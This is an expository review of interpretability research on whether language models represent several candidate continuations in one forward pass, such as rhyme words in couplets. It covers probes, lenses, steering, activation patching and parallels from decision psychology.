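# Several candidate continuations held within a language model's forward pass

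## How a language model could hold more than one future word

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. It writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next. The network computes with long vectors of numbers, and researchers have found that these vectors often carry information about words the model has not yet written. Sometimes they seem to carry several such words at once, though only one can appear in the finished sentence. The best-known pair is "rabbit" and "habit", from an experiment on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

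Researchers don't yet know how often a model represents alternative continuations as separate items, or whether a model that does so compares them or just has them active at the same time. Understanding either question requires some idea of how the network stores and moves information.

### One line of verse through the network

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) prompt models with a request for a rhyming couplet, followed by the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a line break. A model that can rhyme might continue, "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

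The model first splits the prompt into tokens. The split varies by model; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The line break is also a token, and an important one. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, typically with thousands of entries, and the network passes these vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Researchers often call it an activation, and call the series of hidden states at one position the residual stream.

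Each layer does two jobs. Attention brings in information from other positions: it computes a weight for every position it may read and adds up what those positions hold, in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward network (often "MLP") then transforms each position by itself. Both add their result to the vector that is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as

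h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h(next) = h′ + FeedForward(h′).

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so whatever layer 10 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by giving token i, with logit zᵢ, a probability of exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. A forward pass is one such run, from the text so far to a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule then picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities. If it picks "and", the program appends "and" to the text and runs another forward pass to get "hoped".

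### The next word and the eighth

In one sense, every forward pass ends with several possible words, because the softmax spreads probability over many tokens. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small model the words "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model put 65% of the probability on "basketball" and the rest on other tokens. They also found units inside the network that promote "basketball", "football" and other sports together.

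"Night" is a harder case because it is the eighth word of the second line. At the line break, the model's output gives probabilities for the first word of that line, perhaps "and" or "she", and "night" gets little probability because few lines open with it. Every language model also implies a probability that the line will end in "night". Calculating it would mean multiplying the probabilities of the successive words in each possible line, such as "and" and then "hoped" after "and", and adding up the results for the lines that end in "night". This would require running the model a great many times. The hidden states at the line break may well contain nothing corresponding to "night", even though this probability can be calculated.

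The architecture allows a model to hold more than one future word. A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states at a line break stay the same as later text is added, and every later position can read them. In the couplets that Ma and Rui collected, the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break. If the states at the break represent "night", attention can retrieve that information at the fourth token, when the model is settling on "dawn", and again at the eighth. However, each layer reads the output of the layer below it, so information that forms at the line break only in layer 30 is available to later positions only from layer 31 upwards.

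The architecture allows a model to hold several candidate words in advance but does not require it to. Because the word "fright" also stays readable, a model could improvise for seven tokens, then look back at "fright" and choose whichever rhyme still fits. The couplet might be identical either way, and a reader with only the text could not tell which method the model had used.

A single vector could hold two words as a sum of two directions. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states, although Barez and colleagues stress that this is an approximation, since some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces instead. Suppose "night" has the direction n and "light" the direction l. A hidden state that includes 0.8n + 0.6l carries both, and a later layer can measure how much of each is present by taking a dot product with its direction. This works cleanly when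 the directions are close to perpendicular, and a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred recognisable units active at each token position, so two rhyme words would fit without trouble.

### What "several continuations" can mean

If a researcher reports that a model holds several continuations at the end of "She felt a sudden sense of fright", that could describe three different situations.

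The hidden state may represent possible future words separately. For example, it might represent both "night" and "light", and an experimenter could weaken either one without affecting the other. Each would then be a candidate, meaning a specific future word, answer or path that the model could still produce and that the network represents separately from the alternatives.

The state may instead hold only a constraint, the requirement that the last word end in "-ight". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rhyme family" for all the words that rhyme with one another. Many words belong to the "-ight" family, but the network would be holding only one item, the constraint they all satisfy.

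A single constraint can look like several candidate words, because any method that decodes a hidden state into words will return a list. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read lists of eighty words. At each comma, they decoded the words that the hidden states were disposed to produce. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read showed up at any one comma, and just one or two at any single layer. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all eighty showed up within the first few items, including animals that the list had not reached yet, which the model could hardly have been remembering. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the shared category, and that the category appears in the readout as a collection of its members. A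 readout full of rhyming words may likewise reflect a representation of the rhyme rather than of several candidate words.

Finally, the state may represent whole sequences, for instance "and hoped that dawn would end the night" alongside "and reached to find the bedside light". This requires much more than representing two last words, since the state must also record which middle belongs with which ending. A readout showing "dawn", "bedside", "night" and "light" would not establish whether it does. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, which treats a hidden state as a loose collection of concepts and does not show how they fit together.

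### Tools for finding a word, and for testing its use

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's tools into those that observe hidden states and those that change them. Observing hidden states can show that they contain information, but showing that the model uses that information generally requires changing the states.

A language model can represent a word in its hidden states without depending on it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found the word "Spanish" in its hidden states whether they asked it to name the language or simply to continue the text. When they overwrote "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so plain continuation did not depend on that representation.

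A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden state. Ma and Rui use the form softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state. They had a model complete 1,000 couplets, then fitted W and b to predict the rhyme word the model went on to write from its hidden state at the line break. If a probe succeeds on couplets it was not fitted on, the hidden state contains information about the rhyme word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this may not be evidence of planning, since a probe would also do well on a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Nor does a probe that splits its probability between "night" and "light" show that the state holds both words, because the state may hold only "-ight", which fits either.

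The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding to a middle layer's hidden state, as if it were the last layer's, and returns a ranked list of tokens. This assumes that middle layers store a word along the same direction as the last layer does. The assumption is poor in early layers, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the method fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens, a variant, fits a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output, but it tends to show that output too early.

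The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced and used on the word lists, corrects the directions in another way. It measures how a small change in a hidden state would shift the final-layer states at the same position and all later ones, averages this over a thousand prompts, and uses the average as a translation. Because it includes later positions, it suits words that are not yet due. However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the measured influence falls on the same or neighbouring positions, plus a few critical ones. All these lenses show which words are present. The Jacobian lens also measures cause and effect, but only as an average over many texts, so it cannot establish that the model used a word in a particular text, and the "Spanish" result came from the swap instead.

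Single neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts, which is one reason researchers look for sparse features instead. A feature is a direction or unit that is active for one recognisable concept. One way to find features is to train a transcoder, a substitute for a feed-forward layer. It takes the same input, computes a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds the layer's output from the rest. Each number in the list is a feature, which people label by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. If "night", "light" and the sound "-ight" each had a feature, researchers could measure and adjust the three separately. An active feature still shows only that something is present, and its label is a matter of judgement.

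An attribution graph joins such features into an account of how the model arrived at one output. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The strength of an edge between two features is the activation of the first times the weight that connects it to the second. The graph is a hypothesis about how the original model uses these features, because it describes a substitute network. The largest substitute for their 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. When they study a single prompt, they add the errors back in so that the outputs match exactly, but the two networks may still compute those outputs differently. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so it can trace what information moved from the line break to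 a later word, but it cannot explain why the model attended to the line break. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by altering features in the original model.

Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state, or changing features in it, and watching the output. Maar and colleagues take the average hidden state at the end of lines that rhyme one way, subtract the average for lines that rhyme another way, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token. After a first line ending in "wing", the model Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". This shows that later text depends on what the steered position holds, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have put anything similar there by itself. Because the vector averages over a whole rhyme family, it is much more likely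 to carry a constraint on the rhyme than a particular candidate word.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one the network produced on a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two landmarks. The model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then on "The Colosseum is in", and then on the Colosseum prompt again with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that one state was enough to change it. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information is elsewhere. Patching gives direct evidence that the model uses the information in a state, but it replaces the state's entire contents at once. If the state at the line break after "wing" is patched into the "fright" couplet, the second line may well end in "sing", but that wouldn't show whether the patch carried the word "sing", several "-ing"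 words or only the sound.

### Forward and backward planning

Studies of rhyme in language models look for what they call planning, which they divide into two kinds. In forward planning, the model represents a future word early, and that representation causes it to produce the word later. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the future word.

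Authors differ in how strictly they define these notions. Maar and colleagues require only that a representation encode properties of the later word, such as its rhyme family. Hanna and Ameisen require it to encode a specific token or concept at least two tokens ahead, and they call this planning only if the same representation also shapes the words in between. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as early as the word "Texas", and deleting that representation might stop "Austin" from appearing. That would be forward planning, but the model would not have worked backwards from the goal, because it would have produced "is" anyway. Their stricter standard is more useful here because it at least requires researchers to identify what the model represents.

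In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the Jacobian lens showed "fight" at the start of that second line. When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the hidden states, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the change affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. A planning site is a token position where altering the represented word changes what the model later writes. In couplets, Ma and Rui look for planning sites at the last word of the first line and at the line break after it.

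A model meets either definition of planning if it represents just one future word. In the soldier couplet, the experimenters supplied "light", so the swap doesn't show whether the hidden state already contained "light" as an alternative to "fight". Finding out whether the model compared the two words would take a separate test.

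## What would distinguish comparing candidates from having them active together

Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", and at the line break a researcher decodes two rough rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". Whether the network is comparing the two words depends on how they affect each other and on what determines which one is used.

### Five grades

The network may hold only a constraint, such as a final "-abbit" sound that both words satisfy.

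In co-activation, the network represents the two words separately, and neither representation affects the strength of the other. "Habit" could be active in this way without influencing the text.

In output competition, each word raises its own logit at the point where the rhyme word is due, and the two words first interact in the final softmax. Since the probabilities add up to one, a higher probability for "rabbit" leaves less for "habit".

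In inhibition, the strength of one word lowers the strength of the other at some layer before the output.

In evaluation, the network computes how well each word would work as an ending, for instance whether a sensible line can lead up to it, and the results determine which word it writes. Only evaluation is comparison in the full sense, because inhibition alone could suppress a word just because it is less familiar than the other.

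Evaluation doesn't require inhibition, however. A network could score "rabbit" and "habit" separately and let the two scores meet in the softmax. The grades therefore make overlapping predictions about what happens inside the network when an experimenter removes "rabbit":

| Grade | What the network does | Internal strength of "habit" once "rabbit" is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint only | Holds the rhyme sound | Falls, because both readings come from one item |
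| Co-activation | Holds both words without interaction | Stays the same |
| Output competition | Holds both words, which meet in the final softmax | Stays the same, though the probability of "habit" rises |
| Inhibition | Lowers each word according to the strength of the other | Rises |
| Evaluation | Scores how each word would work out and selects by the scores | Rises or stays the same, depending on whether the scores interact before selection |

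### Rabbit at 2.0, habit at 1.5

In a hypothetical example, "rabbit" has a strength of 2.0 and "habit" has a strength of 1.5, and these strengths serve as their logits when the rhyme word is due. A softmax over these two words alone gives "rabbit" a probability of exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.5)) = 7.39 / 11.87 = 0.62, and "habit" 0.38. If an experimenter sets the strength of "rabbit" to zero, "habit" stays at 1.5 and becomes the more likely word.

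If a later layer subtracts half of each word's strength from the other, "rabbit" drops to 2.0 − 0.75 = 1.25 and "habit" to 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. If the experimenter sets "rabbit" to zero before this layer, the layer subtracts nothing from "habit", which stays at 1.5.

Removing "rabbit" moves the output to "habit" in both networks. Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which suppressing "rabbit" led the model to end its line with "habit", is therefore compatible with either. As Sion (2026) stresses in *Before the Choice*, the same visible choice can come from different internal processes. The strength of "habit" after the removal is also the same in both networks, 1.5. Only its starting strength differs, so a researcher has to measure it both before and after the removal. It rises by 1.0 in the network with inhibition and does not change in the one without.

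More precise output probabilities would not show whether the candidates interact. The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and the subtraction widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.75, which changes the probabilities to 0.68 and 0.32. A network with no interaction and strengths of 3.0 and 2.25 gives the same probabilities. Both networks also give "habit" a probability of 0.90 when "rabbit" is set to zero. The match holds for any number of candidates. If each loses a share w of its rivals' combined strength, every gap grows by a factor of 1 + w, as it would if the candidates did not interact and all their strengths were multiplied by 1 + w.

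### Races and inhibition in decision psychology

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. In the standard models of how someone quickly picks the brightest of several patches, evidence for each answer accumulates until the evidence for one reaches a threshold and triggers the response. The models differ on whether the evidence building up for one answer affects how it builds up for the others.

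In the linear ballistic accumulator, which Brown and Heathcote (2008) introduced in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, the possible answers do not affect one another. Each answer has its own accumulator, which starts at a random level a and rises at a constant rate d, also drawn at random. It reaches the threshold b after a time of (b − a)/d, and the first accumulator to reach the threshold determines the response. This is an independent race. The word "race" alone does not imply independence, because Heathcote and Matzke (2022) define race models to include those whose accumulators interact as well as those whose accumulators do not.

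The main alternative is the leaky competing accumulator, which Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001). Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012), in *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice*, write the change in accumulator i over a short time dt as

dyᵢ = (Iᵢ − k yᵢ − w Σⱼ yⱼ) dt + noise,

where the sum runs over all the other accumulators. Iᵢ is the incoming evidence, k is the rate at which accumulated evidence leaks away, and w is the strength of inhibition. With k and w both at zero, the equation describes an independent race. The subtraction in the "rabbit" example works like the w term, applied once.

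These models often fit the same choice data, partly because both are flexible. Brown and Heathcote left out inhibition and still reproduced the main patterns of speed and error in data from five earlier experiments. They also cite Ehtibar Dzhafarov's theorem that independent accumulators can produce any reasonable family of response times if the modeller can freely choose how the rates vary.

Bogacz and colleagues report that when the experimenter fixes the moment of response, a leaky competing accumulator whose leak equals its inhibition performs exactly as well as the independent race. A forward pass is more like this case than like a person answering when ready, because it always runs through the same number of layers. Researchers studying language models therefore have no response times to analyze, which have been psychologists' main source of evidence besides the choice itself.

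In *Disentangling Decision Models*, Teodorescu and Usher (2013) point to the tasks as another cause. If people judge whether a line is closer to vertical or to horizontal, tilting it towards vertical also moves it away from horizontal. Evidence in the stimulus for one answer is therefore evidence against the other, so an independent race between them will look competitive.

Their own experiment strengthened a wrong answer while leaving the right one unchanged. Eight students picked the brightest of four flickering patches. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the target's brightness always averaged 0.4. In the harder condition, the strongest wrong patch went up from 0.2 to 0.3, and the other two went down from 0.2 to 0.15 to keep the total the same. If two answers race without affecting each other, speeding up the slower one can only shorten the average response time, because it will win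 some of the races in which the other is slow. If they can hold each other back, a stronger rival may lengthen it. Average response time rose from 1.11 to 1.21 seconds, whereas an independent race predicts a fall.

This is good evidence of competition somewhere in the decision, but it does not show that one accumulator lowers another. The max-minus-next model also predicts the slowdown, though its accumulators never interact. It responds once the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a set margin. *Implications of Visual Attention Phenomena for Models of Preferential Choice* states that, with two options, some forms of inhibition are mathematically identical to a threshold on the difference between the accumulators, so they predict the same choices and response times.

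Psychologists have made some progress by looking for traces of the losing answer. Evans, Dutilh and colleagues (2020), in *Double responding*, studied trials in which people pressed one button and then, almost immediately, the other. If evidence keeps building after the first response, the second press gives some indication of how strong the losing answer still was. Models with inhibition between accumulators generally predicted these presses best, but models without inhibition did almost as well under a different assumption about what triggers the second press. *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* likewise found that an independent race model could fit people's average speed and accuracy but not how often they changed their minds. A researcher with access to a language model's hidden states can measure the losing candidate much more directly.

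### Whether a softmax is already a comparison

One natural objection is that the distinction between output competition and comparison is artificial. A softmax uses every candidate's strength and can raise one probability only by lowering others, which sounds like a comparison. Usage in psychology supports this objection, since Teodorescu and Usher class max-minus-next as a competitive model even though its accumulators interact only in the stopping rule. Some machine-learning researchers use similar language. *CoTS* (2026), which presents a method for reasoning with vectors, defines a "competition ratio" as the second-highest output probability divided by the highest. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) describes an inhibition-based winner-take-all mechanism as functionally equivalent to an extremely sparse softmax.

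The objection is right that a softmax compares logits, but whether it also compares continuations depends on what the logits measure. If "rabbit" has a strength of 2.0 because the network has computed that a good line could end with that word, the softmax completes a comparison of continuations. If the 2.0 reflects only how often the word appears in similar texts, the softmax just ranks two associations. Counting that as a comparison of continuations would mean counting a softmax over a table of word frequencies too. Every language model would then compare continuations at every token, and no experiment could show otherwise.

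Accepting the objection would also obscure when the choice happens. Since neither "rabbit" nor "habit" is likely to open the new line, they compete in the output only when the last word is due. If the model has by then written a line that suits only "rabbit", something before the final softmax favoured that word, so output competition at the rhyme word can't explain backward planning.

Softmaxes inside the network can also produce inhibition. An attention head computes its weights with a softmax, so they add up to 1. If "rabbit" and "habit" were stored at different token positions, a head that read more from one would have to read less from the other. Two words stored in the same hidden state would not compete this way, because the head multiplies the whole vector by a single weight.

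### Tests on a language model

Two candidates may seldom be strong together even if neither inhibits the other. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measures "rivalry" by negative correlations between features and finds it significantly stronger for ambiguous questions at two of thirteen layers. One of these is layer 0, where the network has done very little processing, so differences in the questions' wording might explain the result there. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" would also correlate negatively if few texts called for both words. To find out whether one feature affects the other, an experimenter has to change one of them.

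The most direct test is to weaken "rabbit" in steps and measure "habit" at each step. In the example with inhibition, setting "rabbit" to 2.0, 1.0 and 0 gives 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for "habit". Without interaction, "habit" stays at 1.5 throughout. A single deletion cannot distinguish inhibition that was there all along from a backup that switches on only when something is missing. Intermediate steps can, because with a backup "habit" would stay flat and then jump.

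Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using true-or-false judgements in four open models. They first identified one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the verdict. They then varied that signal from its normal value, λ = 1, to the value for the opposite answer, λ = −1, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. The contributions fitted a straight line,

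E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal and γ is the slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components. For 52 of these it was negative, meaning that the component worked against the main signal and eased off as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths that the researchers had held back. This suggests that apparent compensation after a deletion is often the release of an opposition that was already present. The components are parts of one judgement, however, and nothing in the experiment shows that any of them represents a rival answer, so it is more useful here as a method than as evidence about candidates.

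The rescaling step between layers can produce a false positive for inhibition. It divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, S. Deleting a component usually shrinks the state, so the rest is divided by a smaller number and comes out larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that if the size falls from S to S′, an existing logit grows by (S/S′ − 1) times its value. When S/S′ is 1.02, a logit of 15 gains 0.3, although nothing was inhibiting it. They estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair, the tendency of a network to make up for a deleted part. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5% of the effect they examined. Experimenters can control for rescaling by keeping its factors at their original values. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small, the backup components stood out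 slightly more clearly, so they were not an artifact of rescaling.

A false negative is also possible. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that late feed-forward layers push down whichever token is currently most likely. Once "rabbit" is gone, that token may be "habit", and these layers could hide a real rise in it. Measuring "habit" at several layers, including some before these late ones, would reduce this risk.

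Another test is to inject both candidates into a prompt that suggests neither. The experimenter adds "rabbit" alone, then "habit" alone, then both. If the candidates don't interact, their readings stay at 2.0 and 1.5 when both are present. With the inhibition from the example, the readings fall to 1.25 and 0.5. The two directions may overlap, however. If their cosine is 0.2, adding 2.0 of "rabbit" raises the reading for "habit" by 0.4, which masks part of the inhibition. The injection must also stay within the range the network normally produces, because the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found flattened out beyond it. To rule out rescaling, the experimenter could keep the total constant, as in the brightness task, by injecting an unrelated word at the same strength as the missing candidate whenever only one is present.

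Adding the same amount to both candidates tests whether selection depends on their relative or absolute strength. *Knowing When to Move*, a 2026 review of evidence accumulation models in traffic, makes the same distinction between models that track the difference between two options and models in which each option accumulates evidence towards its own boundary. Raising "rabbit" and "habit" by 1.0 each, to 3.0 and 2.5, leaves the gap at 0.5 and the softmax probabilities at 0.62 and 0.38. But if a future word begins to shape the middle of the line whenever its strength passes 2.2, neither word would do so before the change and both would afterwards. This effect would have to be measured in the middle of the line, because the softmax at the end is always relative. The test cannot separate inhibition from output competition, since both depend only on the gap in this example, but it can detect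 candidates that act independently.

None of these tests shows that the network evaluates anything. To show that, the experimenter has to change how suitable one candidate is without directly affecting the other, then measure both. A first line about giving up smoking would favour "habit", but a fall in "rabbit" could then come directly from the new wording rather than from a comparison with "habit".

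*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why it matters to measure both answers. When the prompt to Llama-3.1-8B included the wrong answer that the model tended to give anyway, that answer rose more than a thousandfold in the ranking of tokens, while the correct answer's rank changed by a factor of just over two. The effect was therefore mostly promotion of the wrong answer, with little suppression of the correct one. Even the small change need not be suppression, because a token loses rank whenever others overtake it. Qwen did show signs of suppression, so a result from one model may not carry over to another.

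A test of evaluation also has to rule out simple association. Telling the model to avoid animals might weaken "rabbit" because the two ideas are close. A rule against words with double letters excludes "rabbit" and allows "habit", but is not associated with either word. If "rabbit" weakened under that rule, and equally familiar words without double letters did not, the network probably checked the word against the rule. The experimenter could then restore "rabbit" to its earlier strength while leaving the rule in the prompt. If the model went back to writing a line that ended in "rabbit", the reduced strength had caused the model to reject the word.

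## Decoding future words from a single hidden state

An experimenter who wants to weaken "rabbit" and see how that affects "habit" must first find both words in the network. Most attempts to read future words out of a language model have only tested how much of the coming text researchers can predict from one hidden state, without using the rest of the text. They can predict a fair amount, but it is much harder to show this way that the state also carries words the model could have written but didn't, mainly because of how probes learn.

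### Two tokens ahead in GPT-J

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model that is now several generations old. One of their examples is "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead to "New", the next token, and they wanted to know whether it also contains "York".

The simplest method is a linear probe. One version maps the hidden state directly to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. Another predicts the model's last-layer hidden state one, two or three tokens later, then applies the model's unembedding to it. This second version works like the tuned lens, except that it predicts the state at a later position.

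Another method copies the hidden state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and lets GPT-J continue from there. If GPT-J writes "New York City", that one state was enough to produce the phrase. This causal test doesn't show that GPT-J depends on that state in the original sentence, where attention can still reach "Madison Square Garden".

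The most successful method replaces the generic prompt with ten vectors. Pal and colleagues trained these separately for each layer so that GPT-J, given the transplanted state, would match its original predictions as closely as possible. With this learned prompt, the top guess for the token after next matched GPT-J's own choice more than 48% of the time. A bigram baseline, which relies only on how often tokens follow one another, reached 20.1%, and the linear probes were right about a quarter of the time on most kinds of token. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers for the token after next and at the last layer for the next token. Accuracy inside multi-token names like "New York" was about the same or slightly lower, at 44%, so such names do not explain the result.

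Pal and colleagues measured the 48% only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The learned prompt also has an advantage over the linear probes because it receives the tokens in between. Its accuracy in predicting "York", for example, depends on both the hidden state and "New", while a linear probe has only the hidden state.

Accuracy also depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. The learned prompt predicted the token after that correctly 95% of the time when GPT-J's confidence was at least 90%, but only 26% of the time when it was below 30%. The method is therefore least accurate when several continuations are plausible, and those cases matter most for the question of whether a model holds several candidates at once.

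Pal and colleagues also built a display that prints the most likely four-token continuation for every layer and position. At the end of "Marty McFly from", the early layers give places such as "Australia" and "Boston", and later ones give "Back to the Future". Because the display prints only one continuation per layer, it can't show whether a layer held two.

### Why a state would contain later words at all

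Training scores a model at each position only on the next token, so it isn't obvious why the state at "in" should contain "York". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, propose two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. For example, a model at the line break of a couplet might compute "rabbit" purely for use eight tokens later, which would be pre-caching. Or it might represent the poem's scene to choose the first word of the next line, and that representation might also help predict "rabbit", which would be breadcrumbs.

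Pre-caching is possible because of how the training signal travels. The total loss is the sum of the losses ℓⱼ at all positions j. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, the gradient that updates the weights is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j = i train position i to predict its own next token. The terms with j > i train it to help later positions, which read its hidden states through attention. Wu and colleagues delete the terms with j > i and call the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but it isn't trained to make those states useful to later positions. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus a normal model's loss, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

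They first checked the method on an artificial task that calls for pre-caching. The model reads a stream of random numbers, and at some positions it must repeat the current number, while at others it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine as its number arrives makes the sum easier later but doesn't help with the current answer. In one version of the task, a normally trained two-layer model had a loss of 0.003 and a myopic one had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

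On ordinary text the difference was far smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. When the researchers cut off all information from earlier positions, the loss rose to 5.33. Most of the benefit GPT-2 gets from earlier hidden states therefore doesn't depend on training those states to help predict later tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation for small models. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia family, tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the training sequences were only 64 tokens long, which limits how much long-range preparation could help.

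Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another route, which they call circuit sharing. A network applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned for its use at one position will also appear at others. The weights that produce "night" just before the rhyme word might also produce some trace of "night" at the line break, where nothing uses it.

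They measured the three routes in a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so representing them doesn't help predict the next token. For these squares, the influence of the direct training signal was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both had a positive influence, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.55 to 3.05 and 2.93 to 9.91 on their scale. A state can therefore contain information with no immediate use even when preparation for later positions is only part of the cause.

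Repeating such an analysis on a large model would mean retraining it, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They deleted one sparse feature at a time and recorded how far the model's predictions moved at each later position. If Dⱼ is the change in the prediction of token j after an edit at position i, the ratio

Q = (Σⱼ>ᵢ₊₁ Dⱼ) / Dᵢ₊₁

is high for a feature that matters mostly to later tokens and low for one that matters mostly to the next token. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead, much like the linear probes in *Future Lens*, and measured how much each map relied on each feature. Features with a high Q contributed less to these maps, and the correlation was negative at every distance they tried. What a linear probe reads as the future thus seems to come mainly from features that are busy with the next token.

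Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is strong evidence about what general-purpose probes pick up, but it may not be informative about poems, because a linear map that has to predict arbitrary tokens in a large, mixed body of text would improve very little by using a feature that helps only with rhymes. Their own work also indicates that pre-caching matters for some kinds of writing. Small models trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, a much wider gap than Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. Simple grammatical features developed about equally well with both kinds of training, so the benefit of pre-caching must come from something else.

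If a probe finds both "rabbit" and "habit" at a line break, the breadcrumbs explanation implies that both readings may be side effects of a feature that the network computes for some other purpose. The probe result alone is therefore not enough to show that the model is holding the two words as alternatives.

### Predicting a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead than a few tokens. They recorded the hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict six properties of the finished response. These were its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in the next sentence of a story, the answer the model would choose to a multiple-choice question after discussing it, whether an answer would be correct, and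 whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes predicted all six better than chance. They also worked, though less well, on datasets they had not been trained on.

On the story task, Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at points within the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. They interpret this as an initial plan, then a phase of word-by-word writing, then a return to the plan. However, they reused probes fitted to hidden states at the end of the prompt, so the dip might mean only that states in the middle of a sentence store the same information in another form, or that the information stays in the prompt's hidden states, where attention can still reach it.

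Hanna and Ameisen's counting example, in which a probe succeeds on a model that does no planning, is a serious objection to calling these results planning. One of the questions asks where people put grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" among the options. The wording largely determines the answer, so a probe trained on a good representation of the question can learn to predict the answer whether or not the model has already chosen one. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the decoded information influences what the model writes.

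Hanna and Ameisen apply a stricter standard, counting a represented future word as planned only if it also shapes the text before it. By that standard, even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model rarely plans several tokens ahead. Probes succeed widely on models half that size, so they are probably detecting something weaker than planning.

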